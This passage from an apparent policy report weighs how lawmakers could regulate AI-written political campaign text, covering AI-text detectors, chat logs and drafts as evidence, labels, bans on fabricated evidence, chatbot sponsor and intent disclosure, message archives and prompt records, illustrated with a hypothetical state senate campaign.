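| Did AI choose most of the final words? | Yes if Claude rephrased the draft, no if it only deleted sentences |
| Did AI substantially change the meaning of a person's draft? | Probably not, if the shorter version makes the same points |

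Detectors and watermarks mainly provide evidence about the final wording. If the aide had rewritten the outline and sent her own version, there would probably be no trace of Claude, even though it had planned the whole argument. The EU's drafters considered separate categories for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content but dropped them from the final code.

Saha and colleagues tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on reviews written partly by a person and partly by a model. When a model expanded a person's main points into a full review, Pangram labeled 93% "AI" and GPTZero 89%, although the person had supplied the judgments. When a model only polished a review that a person had written, each detector labeled about 3% "AI". But Pangram labeled 75% of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero labeled only 10.5% "Human" and most of the others "Mixed". A law that adopted a detector's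 categories would therefore treat the same email differently depending on which detector the regulator used.

### Records and witnesses

Other evidence can show how a campaign produced a message, which a detector cannot.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reports and vendor invoices | The campaign paid for an AI tool | Whether anyone used it for this message |
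| An AI company's chat logs | What someone requested and what the model wrote | Later edits, and who was using the account |
| The campaign's drafts and version history | Who changed the text, and when | Whether someone pasted in text from a private chatbot account |
| Testimony from an aide or consultant | Who used the model, who checked the result and what the candidate knew | Whether the witness is honest and remembers correctly |

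Spending records are the easiest evidence to get but the weakest. In the data from Gueorguieva and colleagues, 16 candidates had paid for Grammarly, which can generate text but can also just correct spelling. Public boasts have the same weakness. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third in 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). That is good evidence that the group used AI, but it doesn't show which emails AI helped write.

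Chat logs could come close to proof. If a log contains the same 150 words that the campaign sent an hour later, the campaign can hardly claim that an aide wrote them alone. Investigators could seek the log with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, but they would need to know which company to ask, and the company would need to have kept the log. The EU's code makes logging optional. If the campaign ran a downloaded model, any logs would be on its own computers.

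A whistleblower could tell investigators where to look. Investigators could also ask a campaign for its drafts when a detector flags a message, even if the flag would not be enough for a penalty. Detectors are better used this way than to decide cases, because a wrongly flagged campaign could clear itself by producing the message's version history.

That defense works only if campaigns keep their drafts. A law could require them to save the prompts, drafts and reviewer's name for each mass message. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) recommends a similar approach in education, where teachers would check drafts and revision logs instead of relying on a detector's score. A dishonest campaign could still fake its records or leave out a prompt. But if it kept no records, a regulator could prove that violation without proving who wrote the message.

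## What other rules could work for text?

Besides requiring labels on AI-written campaign text, lawmakers could ban forged evidence, make chatbots disclose their sponsors and aims, require a public archive of messages, or make campaigns keep records of how they used AI. Most of these rules already exist somewhere in partial form, but no known law makes a campaign disclose what it has told a chatbot to argue.

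Suppose Maria Lopez's campaign for state senate sends a fundraising email to 50,000 supporters. A language model writes 500 versions, each for 100 people, and an aide checks them all. Everything in them is true, but renters read about bus fares and retired homeowners read about property taxes.

The campaign also uses a chatbot to text undecided voters. The bot introduces itself as "an AI assistant with information about the election" and gives only accurate answers. But the campaign has instructed it to win votes for Lopez without mentioning that aim or the campaign.

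### A label on every use of AI

North Dakota's original bill would have required a label on both the email and the chatbot's texts. Sandy McMerty, the deputy secretary of state, told the state's House Government and Veterans Affairs Committee that the label would help people judge when AI might have altered content to promote a candidate. In written testimony, Goldberg compared it to a nutrition label, which informs people about a product and leaves the choice to them. A universal label also spares officials from deciding whether a message is deceptive.

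But people would learn little from a label. Lopez's supporters would find out that AI helped write their email, but not that their neighbors got a different one. The chatbot already identifies itself as AI, so a label would add nothing. AAPC argues that generic labels "tell voters nothing useful", and some advocates of disclosure have a similar complaint. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FCC that vague on-air announcements would not be enough. It wanted procedures for clarifying which parts of an ad were AI-generated, ways to verify this, and limits on the most harmful content.

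Supporters of labels could respond with more specific ones. California's campaign finance regulator put one on its own slides about AI labels, noting that generative AI produced the content and that a member of the commission reviewed it. A similar note on Lopez's email would at least tell recipients that someone had checked it. But if a campaign left the note off, a regulator would still have to prove that a model wrote the email.

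Public Citizen, a leading advocate of state deepfake laws, focuses mostly on media other than text. In its statement on Maryland's law, Ilana Beller, one of its organizers, argued that the remaining states need protections because AI can make "increasingly realistic videos and images". That is a good reason to label a fake recording, but it does not apply to an honest email. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Joseph Morelle, would likewise require a statement only when generative AI produced images, audio or video footage.

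### A ban on fabricated evidence

The AAPC's Meaningful Disclosure Framework, a professional standard for its members, disregards which tool a campaign used. It separates content that makes an argument from content that manufactures proof. Before distributing something, a consultant answers up to three questions:

1. Does the content imply a factual claim, such as that something happened or that someone said something? If not, it is argument and needs no disclosure.
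2. Does the campaign have independent evidence for the claim? If so, the consultant should cite the source, and disclosure is optional.
3. Is the content itself serving as the evidence? If so, the campaign should not distribute it, even with a label. If the consultant is unsure, the campaign should disclose what is real and what someone created.

Suppose Lopez's campaign emails a made-up transcript in which her opponent, Tom Reed, promises donors he will close the county hospital. The transcript is the only evidence that he said this. The framework forbids it even in plain text, because its definition of evidence includes transcripts. Most state deepfake laws would not cover it.

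The test works less well on a simple lie. If the email claims that Reed plans to close the hospital, without a quotation or document, the answer to the third question is arguably no. The framework has no instruction for that answer, so a consultant could conclude that the lie passes.

When disclosure is needed, the AAPC recommends labels such as "Dramatization", "Re-enactment" or "Synthetic voice" instead of "AI-generated". These labels give viewers more useful information. The AAPC's evidence against generic labels comes from its foundation's experiment with a mock mayoral ad. According to Campaigns & Elections, the researchers chose the ad's label because it was the "least descriptive and most generic" form of AI disclosure. They compared it with no label, so their result does not show that "Dramatization" would reduce trust in a candidate any less.

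Consultants have an interest in lighter rules because they sell messages that a label might weaken. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, also opposes blanket labels on ads. It cites a New York University finding that disclosing AI use cut an ad's click-through rate by 31.5%, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026).

This interest is a reason not to rely on the consultants' standard alone, though it does not make their argument wrong. The framework sets out no penalties. It also lets a campaign use an AI clone of its own candidate's voice without a label, although it tells members to obey any stricter law. Public Citizen wants legislation, which would bind campaigns whether or not their consultants belong to the AAPC.

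California regulators draw a similar line between illustration and false evidence. In *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Norton gives examples of when a proposed regulation would require the state's label on political ads. A campaign could use AI to make a small change to a candidate's smile or create a generic picture of a classroom without a label, but it would need one if AI changed supporters' signs so that a real event looked materially different. But California would allow some labeled fakes that the AAPC would forbid altogether, and its rule does not cover plain text.

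Some states already have laws against false campaign statements, whether or not they were made with AI. State and Federal Communications reported that North Dakota's law covers text messages. Wisconsin prohibits knowingly publishing a false representation about a candidate that is intended or tends to affect voting. Goldberg urged North Dakota to follow Wisconsin in making clear that an AI label does not excuse a false ad.

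The main objection to such laws is that they make officials the judges of political truth. They may also be unconstitutional, like the Minnesota law on false statements that the Eighth Circuit struck down in 2014. Legislators could reduce both problems by banning only forged quotations, documents and recordings. It is easier to prove that Reed never gave an interview than that his budget would not "destroy" the hospital. Legislators could also ban lies about how to vote. Goldberg points out that the Supreme Court has said states may prohibit these.

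A ban on fabrication would allow both Lopez's email and chatbot, because neither contains anything false. That result is reasonable for the email but less satisfactory for the chatbot, which misleads voters about its purpose. None of the nine worked examples in the AAPC's framework involves a chatbot.

### Chatbots that disclose their sponsor and aim

The voters who hear from Lopez's chatbot don't know that her campaign sent it or that it is trying to win their votes. One notice could disclose both facts: "I'm an AI system working for Lopez for Senate. My instructions are to persuade you to vote for her." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr favor disclosing a chatbot's intent and instructions as well as its identity. In their experiment, such a disclosure cut persuasion by about half.

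Real campaign texts can also leave voters unsure of a bot's purpose. The chatbot in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race texted voters its sponsors had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The sponsors said they wanted to help voters "make an informed decision", but they were also trying to elect Chris Taylor. Ohio voter Stefanie Party complained that even when an AI claims to give her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that" (Javaid, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026).

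Javaid also reports that North Dakota and California already require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the statutes do not support this. North Dakota's law exempts plain AI-written text, and California's bot law covers only bots meant to deceive.

The failed California bill AB 410 would have required bots to identify themselves as bots at first contact and to answer truthfully if asked whether they were human. Public lawyers could have sought $1,000 per violation. But the bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and it did not require them to name a sponsor or disclose their instructions. Lopez's chatbot would have complied without any changes to its messages.

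A New Jersey bill would require disclosure when generative AI runs a chatbot that provides election information. One Assembly committee referred it to another in March 2026, according to PRIA's *NJ A4729* (2026). For now, disclosure in most of the United States depends largely on vendors and their clients. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin bot, encourages campaigns to mention the AI in their opening text.

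Campaigns would write their own intent disclosures, so the disclosures could be misleading. Lopez's campaign might describe the bot's aim as "helping voters understand the issues", which is misleading but not quite false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this risk and argue that the duty to disclose should be binding and open to audit. A regulator could then compare the disclosure with the bot's instructions.

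Campaigns would also object that the government should not force them to make their arguments less persuasive. The state could reply that campaigns would lose only the influence they gained by hiding their purpose. That reply is only partly convincing, because some voters might disregard accurate information once they saw the notice. Requiring campaigns to name the sponsor would be easier to defend, since they already do this on other messages.

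### A public archive of every version

An archive would show how a campaign tailors its messages, which an AI-use label does not. If Lopez had to file all 500 versions of her email and note who received each one, reporters could see what she told renters and homeowners and whether she had made them incompatible promises. Few supporters would search the archive, but they would benefit when rivals and reporters did.

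Los Angeles already has an archive of this kind. City committees must electronically file every campaign communication they distribute to 200 or more people, within 24 hours or five days depending on when they send it, according to the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission. New York's filing rule covers paid emails and texts sent to 500 or more people. However, most committees file the copies with their post-election reports, according to the New York State Board of Elections' *Disclosure of Campaign Materials*, so voters cannot use them before the election. Independent groups have to file sooner.

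Lopez's email could escape both requirements if each version counted as a separate message, because each goes to only 100 people. California has a better way of counting for sponsor disclaimers. The California Fair Political Practices Commission says they are required on mass emails of more than 200 "similar" pieces. An archive law could go further and count every version of the same appeal together, however different the wording.

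The Los Angeles and New York rules focus on copies of messages rather than on who receives each version. Washington State requires commercial advertisers to keep records of who bought an ad, what it cost, and how it was targeted and distributed (Sridhar). In Canada, some online platforms must keep a public registry of election ads that shows who authorized them (Sridhar, *Before the Ad Runs*). Such a paid-ad registry would not normally include a campaign's own emails or chatbot replies.

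Campaigns could object that an archive would expose their strategy. This objection is fairly weak for mass emails, since rivals can already join a mailing list. Privacy is a bigger problem for chatbots. Vector Political, which runs AI texting programs, told NPR that about 5% to 10% of people reply to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. These people may reveal details about their health, finances or political opinions. The archive could protect them by including the bot's opening text, sponsor and instructions but leaving out the conversations.

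An archive is also easier to enforce than a label. If a voter forwards an unfiled version of Lopez's email, the regulator must prove that her committee sent it and that enough people received it, but not that AI wrote it.

### Records of prompts and outputs

Records kept inside a campaign would help investigators more than voters. A rule could require a campaign to save its prompts, the instructions for any chatbot, the final messages, and the name of whoever approved them. For Lopez's email, the records would show how the campaign divided its supporters. For the chatbot, they would include the instruction to hide its aim, which a regulator would need as evidence to enforce an intent disclosure.

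India's Election Commission already requires parties to keep such records for AI-generated campaign material and can ask to see them (Deccan Herald's *EC issues advisory to political parties on using AI-generated content* (2025)). The order applies to all general elections and by-elections until further notice (Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025)). Published accounts of the order do not specifically mention prompts. In Los Angeles, campaign committees and their suppliers must keep financial records for at least four years, so a duty to keep AI records could build on an existing routine.

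Prompts can reveal a campaign's plans, and a partisan official could misuse them. A law could reduce this risk by leaving the records with the campaign or its vendor and requiring a specific complaint or a court order before officials could see them. It could also exempt very small campaigns and set a date for deleting voters' conversations. Even so, a volunteer could draft messages on a personal account, and the campaign would then have no records of them to keep.

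### The designs applied to both messages

The first table shows what people would learn if Lopez's campaign followed each rule.

| Design | The email in 500 versions | The chatbot with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Label on every use of AI | AI helped write it | Nothing new, since the bot already says it is AI |
| Ban on fabricated evidence | Nothing, because the email is true | Nothing, because the answers are accurate |
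| Chatbot identity, sponsor and intent disclosure | Nothing, because the rule covers only chatbots | Lopez's campaign runs the bot and wants their votes |
| Public archive with targeting | What other groups received, if someone looks | The sponsor and instructions, if someone looks |
| Internal records | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The second table shows what a regulator would have to prove if the campaign broke the rule, and whether anything similar is already law.

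| Design | What the regulator must prove | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Label on every use of AI | A model helped write the unlabeled email or replies | Only in bills that failed or changed; the EU requires labels on some unreviewed text |
| Ban on fabricated evidence | Neither message breaks the rule | Partly, in state laws on false statements; the AAPC's test is voluntary |
| Chatbot identity, sponsor and intent disclosure | The bot gave no notice, or the notice does not match its instructions | Identity disclosure is law in the EU and Brazil; intent disclosure is only a proposal |
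| Public archive with targeting | The campaign sent a message, or used a bot, that it did not file properly | Los Angeles and New York archive messages; a full archive of versions, audiences and bot instructions is only a proposal |
| Internal records | The required records are missing or false | India requires records of AI-generated material; a specific duty to save prompts is only a proposal |
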